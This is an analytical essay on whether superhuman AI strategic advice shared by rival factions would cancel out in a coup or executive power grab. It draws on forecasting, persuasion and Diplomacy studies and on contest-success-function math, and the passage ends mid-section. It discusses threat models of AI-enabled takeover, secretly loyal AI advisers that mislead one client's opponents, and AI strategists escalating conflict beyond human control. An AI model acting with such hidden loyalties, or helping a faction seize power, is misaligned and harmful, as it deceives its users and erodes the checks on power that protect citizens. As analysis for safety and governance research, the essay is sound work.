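# Relative and absolute advantage when rival factions all have superhuman strategic advice

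## Relative and absolute advantage in a struggle for power

A relative advantage is an ability that helps a faction because its rivals have less of it. An absolute advantage is an ability that lets a faction do something, or do it well enough, whatever its rivals can do. A party with a shrewder campaign manager than its opponent has a relative advantage, and loses it on the day the opponent hires someone equally shrewd. An army with boats has an absolute advantage at a river, because it can cross whether or not the enemy owns boats too. (Economists who study trade use "absolute advantage" in a different sense, for making a good with fewer inputs than another producer needs.)

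The distinction bears on artificial intelligence because AI systems may come to give better strategic advice than any human. Strategic advice means help with planning, forecasting, negotiation and persuasion, but not the weapons or troops used to act on it. How close present systems are to that level is a separate question from what would happen if every faction had such an adviser. The advisers' effects might cancel out, like those of two equally good campaign managers. But equal access can also favor one side. If both armies at the river get boats, the army that wanted to cross gains at the expense of the one relying on the river for defense, although both now own the same equipment.

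A well-known source for the argument that the advantages cancel out is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought on how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country. In it, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued that if everyone had the AI capabilities that help with seizing power, a takeover would still be hard, because "different actors could keep each other in check". They made this claim in a single sentence of a long report and expect access to become concentrated instead, but part of what they recommend depends on the claim.

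### Plotters, defenders and two kinds of coup

Plotters try to seize power unlawfully, and defenders try to keep the lawful order in place. Each side enters the struggle with structural resources, meaning whatever it holds before planning starts, such as armed units, public office, money, legal authority, information and popular support. An adviser can help a side use these resources well or tell it how to get more, but cannot provide them itself.

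In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Davidson describes two main forms of coup. In a military coup, senior officers order units to seize important buildings and intimidate anyone who might resist, then announce that they now govern. The change is abrupt and plainly illegal. In an executive coup, or self-coup, a head of state who holds office lawfully but under many constraints puts loyalists into the courts and the legislature and changes the law to draw power into the executive. Eventually no real check remains, though observers may disagree about when that happened. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy in the middle of the twentieth century but which most observers regarded as authoritarian by 2020.

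He considers mature democracies fairly robust against military coups and noticeably less robust against executive ones. A good strategist also has more chances to help in an executive coup, because it is a long contest of appointments, lawsuits, elections and bargains in which each side responds to the other's moves. In a military coup, the planning is concentrated around one short event.

In an imaginary country, the president commands the armed forces, runs the ministries and nominates judges. The legislature passes the budget and can investigate and remove the president. The president's faction, the plotters, wants to end these limits, and most of the legislature wants to keep them. Both sides consult the same AI adviser, which plans better than any human, and have equal computing power to run it.

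### Exclusive access and shared access

Davidson and his co-authors were writing about AI systems well beyond those that existed at the time, ones that surpass top human experts in the fields that matter for taking power, including weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. They named three sources of danger. Leaders might staff the army and the government with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone might build in a secret loyalty, so that a system appears to serve an institution while working for one person. Or a few people might have exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. The sentence about actors checking each other belongs to this third danger, and describes the safe condition that Davidson and his co-authors expect the world to leave.

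They gave two sets of reasons for expecting that. The first concerns the number of developers. Training costs keep rising, governments may merge projects for security, and the first developer to automate AI research could pull away from the rest. In a footnote, Davidson put a 40% chance on better software alone producing as much progress in the first four months of fully automated research as three years did at recent rates, which he compared to the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Under those conditions, a rival four months behind would be too far behind to compete. The second set concerns people inside a project. Its leaders could keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves on security grounds, and once AI does the research, fewer employees would need access.

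The paper also listed evidence against its own forecast. The number of groups training models near the frontier had grown in recent years, and the computing needed to reach any fixed level of performance was falling about threefold a year, so less wealthy groups could often match a frontier capability one or two years later. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, considers the possibility that commercial competition stays strong and puts ever smarter models in everyone's hands, which could even out differences in ability between people. A world in which all the factions have superb advisers is therefore a real possibility. Davidson and his colleagues would like governments and companies to aim for such a world, at least where strategy is concerned.

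Davidson and colleagues recommend different levels of access for different capabilities. They would not share military capabilities widely, and would have several government bodies oversee them. They would give cyber capabilities first to the people who secure critical systems, and AI research capabilities to employees and auditors. They would typically share strategic capabilities widely, because they think broad access does good and stops any one actor from gaining an overwhelming lead. Where publication would enable misuse or cause disruption, they want developers to give access instead to a range of independent parties, including board members, auditors, foreign governments and representatives of all political parties. These parties should get the same level of access as the head of state and the company's executives.

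They hedged this advice because they were unsure how large an advantage AI would have over humans in politics and strategy. One reason for doubt was that putting more people on such problems seems to help less than it does in technology research. They also made an exception for persuasion, which might destabilise a society if it became very powerful and everyone had it. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* makes much the same recommendation, that capabilities be shared broadly to create checks and balances, but cautions that distributing powerful AI widely has its own risks.

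The claim is about a world where everyone has all the capabilities, including weapons design and hacking, but the recommendation is to spread strategic advice widely while keeping the military capabilities restricted, for good reasons. If governments followed the recommendation, factions would have equal advice but very unequal force. It is harder to say whether they could still check each other then than if everyone had all the capabilities.

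### What mutual checking takes for granted

Equal access to a model does not guarantee equal advice. Davidson and colleagues pointed out that an imbalance remains if one actor owns most of the computing power needed to get the best out of a shared model. OpenAI's o1 model, for instance, improved its score on a mathematics competition from around 20% to around 80% when it used more computing power to answer. Leaders of a project might also conceal how good their internal systems are, in which case the defenders would not know that they had fallen behind. The adviser must also be honest with everyone. A secretly loyal system could do its best work for one client while misleading that client's opponents, so a legislature that shared an adviser with the president might be worse off than one with a mediocre adviser of its own. The example of the imaginary country assumes that none of these problems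 arise, but a real country would have to prevent them.

Even if they manage to, the defenders must still be able to act on what they learn. Filan asked Davidson why, if powerful AI lets someone do a bad thing, other people would not use powerful AI to stop it. Davidson answered that a president's advantage may come from something other than advice. If the government owns military robots and the president decides which software runs on them, nobody else can install a different system. Rival AIs could analyse the situation and recommend a response, but they would have no legal authority to carry it out. He accepted that this would be different where human employees still do the work, since they could bring in their own AI tools. So the legislature in the imaginary country may know exactly which order it wants to reverse but have no one who will obey it.

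The defenders must also want to act, since advice only helps people pursue the aims they have. Most powerful people stand to lose from someone else's seizure of power, and 80,000 Hours expects them to "fight tooth and nail" to keep what they have. But an executive coup works largely by changing who sits in the institutions that check the executive. A legislature dominated by the president's loyalists may have an excellent adviser and never ask it how to resist the president.

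Rose Hadshar, who made the original claim with two co-authors, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview for 80,000 Hours that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human levels of speed and ability, and that they may not carry over to AI speeds. An adviser could draft a bill for the legislature in seconds, but the legislature would still need a majority, a sitting day and perhaps a court willing to hear the case, while a president can sign an order at once. The worry that legal limits are weaker than they look long predates AI. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), the first post on the blog of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, opens with James Madison's question of whether "parchment barriers" would be enough against "the encroaching spirit of power".

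Power can be concentrated even when access to AI is wide. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes a developer that makes its systems available to everybody and still captures almost all of the economic benefit because of how the market works. A faction allied with that developer would have far more money than its rivals, even though they all had the same adviser.

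None of these conditions is absurd, and some countries may meet most of them. But even if a country met them all, rival factions would check each other only if their gains from better advice offset each other. Whether the gains offset depends on what the advice does for each side.

### Four ways advice can enter the contest

Advice can multiply the effect of resources that a side already has. With a better plan, the president's faction gets more out of each appointment and speech, and the legislature gets more out of each hearing and budget vote. If advice multiplies both sides' strength equally, the ratio between them stays the same but the gap widens. For example, if both sides double from 30 and 10 to 60 and 20, the stronger side is still three times as strong, but its lead has grown from 20 to 40. The gains therefore cancel if the odds of winning depend on the ratio, but may not cancel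 if they depend on the gap.

Superhuman advice can also remove errors. Without it, the president's people might issue a clumsy order that turns the officer corps against them, or the legislature might miss the deadline for a legal challenge. A superhuman adviser would warn each of them in time. These gains cancel if both sides were equally likely to blunder and equally dependent on the other's blunders. But a side with fewer resources may have had little hope of winning unless its opponent made mistakes, and that side loses more than it gains when both sides stop making them.

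The search for vulnerabilities is less symmetrical, because equal skill at finding them cancels out only if defenders can close them as quickly and easily as plotters can use them. A vulnerability is any single legal, military, technical or personal point of failure that would let the plotters win. Suppose the country's emergency law contains a loophole that would let a president suspend the legislature, and both factions' advisers find it at the same time. The president can invoke it immediately. The legislature has to amend the law over the objections of the president's supporters, and even then a second loophole may remain.

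The last channel is the need for other people's cooperation, which large undertakings have always required. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours, and even a dictator needs officials to process paperwork and soldiers to follow orders. Davidson and colleagues regard human reluctance to follow unlawful orders as one of the most important checks on power in history. An AI adviser immediately removes a small part of this dependence, because a president no longer needs a circle of human lawyers and planners, any of whom might refuse or go to the press. AI that could replace officials and soldiers would remove far more. Equal gains may not cancel at all here, because the president's need for other people's help protected the legislature, and giving the legislature an identical adviser does not restore that need.

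## How good AI strategic advice is, and where more skill stops helping

The advisers in the imaginary country plan better than any human. Nobody has tested a real AI system on that whole job by having it advise a faction and seeing who ended up in power. Researchers have tested parts of the job separately: negotiating with rivals in a board game, predicting events, and changing people's minds. By late 2026, AI systems were about as good as strong human teams at short-range forecasting and better than expert humans at persuasion by text, though under conditions much easier than politics.

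### Negotiation in the game of Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players fight over pre-First World War Europe. Each turn they talk, privately or in front of everyone, and then give their orders at the same time, so a player can promise help and attack instead. Battles involve no dice, and a player wins by controlling 18 of the 34 supply centres.

Meta's Cicero reached human level at Diplomacy in 2022. It combined a planning algorithm with a small language model that handled communication, and it needed extensive training on human play. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) cites a later analysis by Wongkamjan and others, which found that Cicero won mainly by choosing better moves and much less by communicating well.

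Duffy and colleagues tested whether language models could play Diplomacy without special training. Each model they benchmarked played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, and earned points for surviving, holding supply centres and winning early. Larger models scored higher on average, though the game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid. The models, which included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, dated from 2025, so newer ones may well play better.

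Some of their side experiments matter more for politics than the ranking does. When they rewrote the instructions for one small model to make it attack more, without changing the model itself, it went from winning 3 games in 10 to winning 9. Ten games is a small sample, but the size of the jump suggests that two factions with the same adviser could get very different advice if one knew better how to ask.

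They also compared o3 with a Chinese model, Kimi K2, with and without conversation. o3 finished 3.1 points ahead without conversation, roughly the value of three extra supply centres, but only 0.65 points ahead with it, a lead that could easily have been chance. Duffy and colleagues suspected that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to take their territory. If they are right, having to deal with others can reduce a better planner's lead, although one pair of models is weak evidence for that.

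Diplomacy leaves out much of a real struggle for power. Every player sees all the pieces and knows all the rules, and armies always obey valid orders, whereas in a coup the main uncertainty is often whether the army will obey. These matches also included no human players.

### Forecasting

Planners have to predict what will follow from each option, and forecasting is the part of strategic advice that researchers have measured most carefully. The usual metric is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

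In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best language model and 0.081 for superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. Brier scores measure forecasting error, so lower is better. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the firm Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current news and combines the forecasts of several models.

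Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people who had worked largely alone and rarely updated them, whereas teams that discuss and revise their forecasts do better. It also criticized the questions, which included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to object, but the institute had also warned that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

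Live contests avoid the problem of comparing AI with old human forecasts. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The cup is a seasonal tournament on a public forecasting site. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

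A separate contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots is a harder test than the Cup, whose human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals were still ahead, but by only 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to rule out chance. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

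These contests mostly ask whether something will happen. A faction needs to know what will happen *if* it acts. The president wants to know whether the head of the army would resign if his deputy were dismissed, and the overall odds of a resignation are much less useful. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post that draws on conversations with Forecasting Research Institute staff, describes an earlier test in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts thought the systems had since improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

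Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose presidents who dismiss generals often face coups soon afterwards. The dismissals may have provoked the coups, or the presidents may have dismissed generals because they already suspected a plot. An adviser has to tell these cases apart, and nobody has yet shown how well AI systems do it. The Cup also covers four months, while an executive coup can take years. Plotters also hide their intentions, a problem that doesn't arise when forecasting the price of oil.

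### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell people whether their partner was a human or an AI.

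The researchers gave most of the human persuaders time to prepare and financial incentives to do well. AI moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, 5.6 points further than winners of a persuasion tournament, 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which their firm had raised money for years. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

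Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for why the AI was more persuasive. They let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the AI's lead over them from 6.0 points to 4.1 (measured against the AI conversations in each study separately). The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters when it was limited to human length and speed. The number of checkable claims in a conversation, about 37 for the AI at full speed and 12 when slowed, predicted persuasion very closely, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

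So the advantage seems to come mostly from volume. Among the people the researchers surveyed again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero. A faction that relied on persuasion through a long executive coup would have to keep repeating its messages, which favours whoever can reach people most often. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that exposure varies much more than persuasiveness in mass communication. A president with friendly broadcasters could therefore keep an advantage over a legislature with an equally persuasive AI.

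The experiments do not show what happens when both sides have the AI, because each conversation had only one persuader. The listeners were also paid volunteers who did not know the persuader, whereas a general deciding whether to join a plot has known the people involved for years and may go to prison for choosing wrongly.

Hackenburg and colleagues raise a further problem with equal access. If both sides depend on the same few systems, the companies that build them can tilt the contest by deciding which positions the systems will argue for, so power passes to those companies even though the rivals are equally equipped.

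### Strategy at machine speed

Politics combines all three skills, and each side reacts to what the other does. In the book chapter *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026), a researcher at the think tank RAND, imagines nations whose AI models guide their policy and mostly compete against other nations' models. He ran scenarios with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, had them react to one another's moves, and then discussed the lessons with them. He calls this evidence anecdotal because it comes from only a few models and scenarios.

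Mazarr came away expecting AI strategists to trade dozens of moves a day, constantly probing for an advantage. Even models that recognised the danger of escalation could get drawn into moves and countermoves that led towards conflict. He fears that human leaders would be unable to control this process and afraid to interrupt it.

None of this requires one side to have a better model. In the imaginary country, two equally good advisers might cancel out each other's advice and still speed up the contest until only the president's side, which could act within hours, kept up. The legislature could match that pace only by letting its adviser act without a vote, which would mean giving up the deliberation it was defending. A handful of role-played scenarios cannot show how likely this is, but they do count against the assumption that equal gains leave everyone where they started.

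### The case for a low ceiling, and the case against

Davidson and his colleagues were unsure how large AI's edge in politics would be. It would be small if, past a low level, more skill barely improves results because the remaining differences in outcome come from chance and missing information.

Forecasting gives some support for this. The Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were about as reliable as regular forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Exceptional skill gave them about eight months of extra foresight, which is valuable but still leaves most of a decade-long struggle unforeseen. Weather forecasts become random after about 15 days, however good the forecaster, because the atmosphere is chaotic.

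*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, claims that by August 2026 none of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters' median forecast, had reliably beaten the market price shown to them with the question. Market prices may already contain nearly everything anyone could know. But with 527 forecasters, some would beat the price by luck, so the test had to be very strict, and a strict test can miss small real advantages. Some systems may also have done little more than repeat the price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

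Some people seem to beat markets. The Hindustan Times reports that a developer at the forecasting firm Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. He is an extreme case and may have been lucky. His profits came from other traders, so they depended on a relative advantage. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky predicts that AI systems will soon dominate these markets and leave little for amateurs. If so, the AI systems' profits should shrink too, since they would mostly be trading with each other.

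The main objection to the low-ceiling view is that predicting events is only part of strategy. Nobody can predict a coin toss, but a good strategist avoids plans that depend on one. Much of what looks like chance in politics also comes from not knowing what other people want. An adviser that worked out what every officer, judge and legislator hoped for and feared could suggest a different offer for each, and could hold all the conversations in one afternoon, when a human chief of staff might manage a few dozen.

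The evidence on persuasion fits this view fairly well, because the AI's advantage came from producing more, and its messages of human length were no better than a debater's. Speed and breadth help in forecasting too. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter post by a forecaster who works with Preseen, estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. The forecaster thinks such systems still have much room to improve, since some faults, such as failing to open certain web pages, should be easy to fix.

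But newsletters don't report an officer's private loyalties. The president may have a security service that reads officers' mail, while the legislature has only rumours. If missing information limits how much skill can help, advice from two identical advisers will stop improving at different points, and the better-informed faction will get the better plan. A low limit would therefore leave the factions unequal and make the structural resources that inform the adviser matter more.

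### What would show that the ceiling is low

One sign that more skill has stopped helping would be forecasting scores that level off well short of perfect while the same models keep improving at mathematics or programming. The narrowing gap between bots and professional forecasters cannot show whether this is happening, because it measures AI against people who increasingly use AI themselves. Detecting a plateau would take several more years of scores on a fixed set of question types.

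Another sign would be cheap systems doing as well as expensive ones. Liang's win is some evidence of this. So is a survey of bot builders that found almost no correlation between development time and score, reported in *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by Metaculus. But the synthesis also found that the five best systems with extra research and checking steps beat a plain model by about as much as the models themselves improve in nine months, so careful engineering still helped in late 2025.

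Games allow a more direct test of whether strategic skill has a ceiling. Duffy and colleagues replayed single critical moments of Diplomacy dozens of times, and the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, because researchers can reload a saved game and change exactly one thing. Researchers could use this method to give a newer model a weaker position against an older one and find the largest handicap it could overcome. If each generation of models overcame a bigger handicap, the ceiling would be far away. If the handicap stopped growing while the models got better at everything else, they would have reached the ceiling, at least in that game. Diplomacy results so far show larger models doing better, but against a weak opponent, so they are little evidence of how much skill helps at the top of the range.

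### What a ceiling does to a lead

How much a better adviser is worth depends partly on whether there is a ceiling beyond which more skill stops helping. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models how AI capabilities spread as training becomes cheaper. In this model, performance depends on how much a developer spends on computing, and the same spending buys more each year. Poorer developers can therefore reach a given level of performance later (the access effect). Richer developers meanwhile move further ahead because their larger budgets also buy more (the performance effect).

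A ceiling on skill weakens the second effect. Suppose one faction's adviser scores 60 on some scale of strategic skill and its rival's scores 40. If both scores double, the lead grows from 20 points to 40. But if no adviser can score above 100, the leader might reach 98 and the rival 90, and the lead shrinks to 8. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further progress hardly matters.

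The ceiling on strategic skill affects how much to fear that a developer a few months ahead could leave everyone else helpless. If the ceiling is low, a legislature using last year's model might get advice nearly as good as the president's. A few months' lead could still be decisive in weapons design or hacking, where the ceiling may be much higher.

Pilz and colleagues note, however, that a small lead can bring very large rewards when models compete directly, as in trading or law. A struggle for office is that kind of competition, so an 8-point gap might still matter a great deal, depending on how sharply the odds of winning respond to a small difference in strength.

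They also separate a lead from the offence–defence balance, meaning how much a defender must spend to offset what an attacker spends. In some fields, a defender with better models can find weaknesses before attackers do. In others (their example is biotechnology), attack may be so much easier that even better models cannot protect the defender. Their argument concerns AI capabilities in general, but it also applies to the imaginary country. Once both advisers are near the ceiling, the legislature can no longer count on being cleverer than the president, and the result depends much more on whether taking power is easier than stopping someone from taking it.

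## Contest formulas: when equal gains cancel out

The value of a small lead depends on how strength affects the chance of winning. Economists describe this with a contest success function, which takes each side's strength or effort and gives its probability of winning. The function can show whether the odds change when equal advice improves both sides by the same amount, though it cannot predict who will win a particular struggle. Most of the literature uses either the ratio formula or the difference formula.

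Let x be the president's strength and y the legislature's. In the ratio formula, the president's probability of winning is

p = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

The exponent r, the contest's decisiveness, sets how strongly a lead in strength raises the chance of winning. With strengths of 2 and 1, the president wins 67% of the time at r = 1, 80% at r = 2 and 94% at r = 4. At r = 0, strength makes no difference and each side wins half the time. At very high values of r, the stronger side is almost certain to win, however small its lead. A strength of 98 against 90 gives a 52% chance at r = 1, 58% at r = 4 and 85% at r = 20.

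The economist Gordon Tullock made this formula the standard tool for studying rent-seeking, spending resources to win an existing privilege, such as a monopoly licence, rather than to produce something new. He had wider uses in mind, and in 1980 he compared his setting to a court trial or "any other two-party conflict" (quoted in Sorokin and Matros, 2026, *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*).

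The difference formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(x − y)))

In the difference formula, only the gap between the strengths matters, and m plays roughly the same role as r in the ratio formula. With strengths of 2 and 1 and m = 1, the president wins 73% of the time. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed this formula because he thought the ratio formula went wrong in some cases. Under the ratio formula, a side that spends nothing loses everything to an opponent that spends anything. Real countries sometimes surrender and keep a good deal, because locating and seizing all the spoils is costly even for an unopposed victor. Hirshleifer also argued that extra troops help most when the two armies are nearly equal, which is true of the difference formula but not of the ratio formula.

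### Multiplied, added and noise-removing gains

Suppose advice multiplies the strength of both sides by the same factor k. In the ratio formula, k^r then appears in every term:

p = k^r x^r / (k^r x^r + k^r y^r) = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

In the ratio formula, an equal proportional gain cancels out, whatever the values of k and r. If the president goes from 2 to 4 and the rival from 1 to 2, the president still wins 67% of the time at r = 1. In the difference formula, the same doubling widens the gap from 1 to 2 and raises the president's chance of winning from 73% to 88%.

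Advice could also add the same amount to each side. If both gain 10 units, the strengths become 12 and 11. The gap is still 1, so the president's chance stays the same under the difference formula, but it drops to 52% under the ratio formula at r = 1.

Finally, advice could remove noise, so that luck and blunders affect the result less. This would raise r or m without making anyone stronger. The table shows the president's chance of winning after each kind of gain, starting from strengths of 2 and 1.

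| Equal gain to both sides | Ratio formula, r = 1 | Difference formula, m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 73% |
| Both strengths double | 67% | 88% |
| Both strengths rise by 10 | 52% | 73% |
| Decisiveness (r or m) doubles | 80% | 88% |

The two 88% figures match because m multiplies the gap in the difference formula, so doubling m has the same effect as doubling both strengths. In the ratio formula, raising m to reduce noise helps the stronger side, while multiplying both strengths by the same factor does not change the odds.

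Equal access to the same legal adviser could reasonably describe different kinds of gain, depending on what the adviser does. Suppose the president has 200 government lawyers, the legislature has 50, and only legal work counts. An AI that does the work of 50 lawyers for each side makes the totals 250 and 100, which lowers the president's chance at r = 1 from 80% to 71%. An AI that makes every existing lawyer twice as productive leaves it at 80%. An AI that stops both teams from missing deadlines and misreading judges makes the contest more decisive, which raises the president's chance.

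A real adviser would probably have both effects, which can offset each other. In the example where both sides gained 10 units, r would have to rise from 1 to about 8 for the president to regain the original 67%. Equal advice can therefore help the weaker side on balance, even if it also removes much of the luck that side relied on.

### Cancellation as an assumption

Both formulas are built so that equal gains cancel out. *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives them from axioms, general conditions that a contest might reasonably meet. The key axiom, independence from irrelevant alternatives, requires that the outcome between two contestants depend only on their own efforts. It leads to formulas in which each side's chance of winning is proportional to some function f of its strength, so the odds between sides of strength x and y are f(x) to f(y).

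Each formula follows from one further condition. For the ratio formula, multiplying every strength by the same factor must leave the odds unchanged. For any factor c, f(cx)/f(x) must then be the same for every x, which is true only of powers such as x^r. For the difference formula, adding the same amount to every strength must leave the odds unchanged. For any amount c, f(x + c)/f(x) must then be the same for every x, which makes f an exponential.

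Citing the ratio formula as evidence that equal advice cancels out would therefore be circular, because anyone who uses it has already assumed that equal multiplied gains cancel. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) suggests that the formula is popular because this property is mathematically convenient, which is no reason to expect politics to have it. A contest also doesn't have to obey either condition exactly. *New contest success functions* (2014) characterised a family of formulas that satisfy a mixture of the two.

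Which condition is more plausible depends on how luck works. Jia and colleagues describe contests in which each side's performance combines its effort with a random element, and the better performance wins. If luck adds a random amount to effort, the result is a formula based on the difference, while luck that multiplies effort can produce the ratio formula. A scandal that loses a party about 50,000 votes, whatever the party's size, is additive luck. When both parties double their support, such a scandal matters half as much, so the stronger party wins more often. A storm that keeps a tenth of a party's supporters at home is multiplicative luck, and it matters just as much after both parties have doubled. Azrieli and Chambers (2024), in *Success functions in large contests*, proved a similar link for contests with very many entrants. If performance is effort plus noise, raising everyone's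 effort by the same amount cannot change anyone's chance of winning.

### Which formula fits a political struggle

Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suited battles on uniform ground, with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He thought the difference formula suited conflicts with places of refuge, imperfect information and a victor who gets tired or distracted. Politics looks more like the second case. A legislature that loses a budget fight still has its seats and supporters, and perhaps friendly courts or regional governments. If the difference formula does fit politics, advice that multiplied both sides' strength equally would favour whichever side was already ahead. But superhuman advisers would also improve information, which might move politics somewhat closer to the conditions for the ratio formula.

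Whether equal gains cancel out in a court case can depend on how effort affects the evidence. Jia and colleagues describe a model by Skaperdas and Vaidya in which a judge weighs evidence from both parties. If more effort reliably produces stronger evidence, the odds take the ratio form. If more effort raises the chance of finding one particular piece of evidence, such as an incriminating memo, the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' chances. Suppose the president and the legislature are suing each other and their advisers search the archives. Advice that doubled both sides' chances of finding their memo would favour the side with the better chance. But a chance cannot exceed 100%, so if both sides' advisers were good enough to find everything, the difference would disappear.

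Researchers have not been able to settle the matter with data even for sport, where records are plentiful. They cannot observe effort, so studies of war use casualties or troop numbers instead. These leave out morale, intelligence and logistics, and the quality of strategic advice would be just as hard to measure. The score also affects how hard people try. In a study of professional basketball, Jia excluded every game in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, because coaches then rest their best players. Struggles for power probably have more of this feedback, since officials desert a president who seems to be losing.

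Even with good data, the formulas are hard to tell apart. Jia and colleagues report that two studies from the 1960s compared versions of the difference formula that assumed slightly different kinds of noise, and reached conflicting conclusions. A later survey concluded that a proper test would need an unrealistic amount of data. The ratio and difference formulas are even harder to tell apart, because the ratio formula is the difference formula applied to the logarithms of the strengths. Which one fits better therefore depends on the units used to measure strength, and political strength has no natural unit.

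The ratio and difference formulas make different predictions about scale. If a faction with 2,000 armed supporters beats one with 1,000 about as often as 20,000 beat 10,000, the ratio formula fits. If the larger contest is much more one-sided, the difference formula fits better. Nobody has a large enough set of otherwise similar coups to test this, and plotters don't disclose how many supporters they have.

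### When the sides choose how much to spend

So far, each side's strength has been fixed. In practice, each side decides how much money, time and political capital to put into the struggle, and equal advice may change that decision even when it does not change the odds.

Suppose both sides value the prize at V, count spending in the same units, and have equal strength for equal spending. The president chooses x to make Vp − x as large as possible. In the ratio formula, one more unit of spending raises the president's chance by

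r x^(r−1) y^r / (x^r + y^r)^2

When the sides spend equally, this comes to r/(4x). The president keeps spending until the next unit brings in exactly what it costs, so Vr/(4x) = 1 and x = rV/4. The legislature does the same sum and gets the same answer. With a prize worth 100, the results are:

| Decisiveness r | Each side spends | Both together | Each side's expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
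| 0.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 1.5 | 37.5 | 75 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0 |

Each side wins half the time in every row, but the rows differ in how much of the prize the two sides use up fighting for it, which economists call rent dissipation. At r = 2 they use up all of it. If equal advice removed noise and took the contest from r = 1 to r = 2, each side would still win half the time, but its expected gain would fall from 25 to zero. Both would be better off if neither had an adviser, but neither could safely give one up alone. Countries in an arms race are in the same position, spending more and more to keep the balance they started with.

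The formula x = rV/4 stops working above r = 2, because each side would be spending more than half the prize's value for half a chance of winning it, and would do better to spend nothing. Tullock's calculations included such cases, with the contestants together spending more than the prize was worth. *Extractive Contest Design* (Kawamori, 2020) proves that they cannot overspend like this in an equilibrium where each side picks a definite amount to spend, meaning that neither side could gain by changing its own amount alone. Above r = 2, two equal rivals have to vary their spending unpredictably. *From Monopoly to Competition* (Deng, Gafni and colleagues, 2021) notes that at the extreme, where the highest spender always wins, contestants expect to gain nothing.

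Kawamori also found that when contestants value the prize equally, exactly two of them spend anything at r = 2, however many there are, and each spends half the prize's value. More of them can take part when the contest is less decisive. If better advice made the contest more decisive, a country with five ambitious factions could therefore end up with only two of them fighting.

Advice that doubles what each unit of spending achieves for both sides leaves p unchanged in the ratio formula, so both sides still spend rV/4. The country may still suffer, since the same money now buys twice as much propaganda or pressure on judges. Advice that instead gives each side 10 free units of strength reduces spending. At r = 1 with a prize of 100, each side still wants a total strength of 25, so it pays for 15 units and expects to gain 35 instead of 25. Only advice that removes noise from the contest produces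 the arms race in the table.

### Peace and surrender under the difference formula

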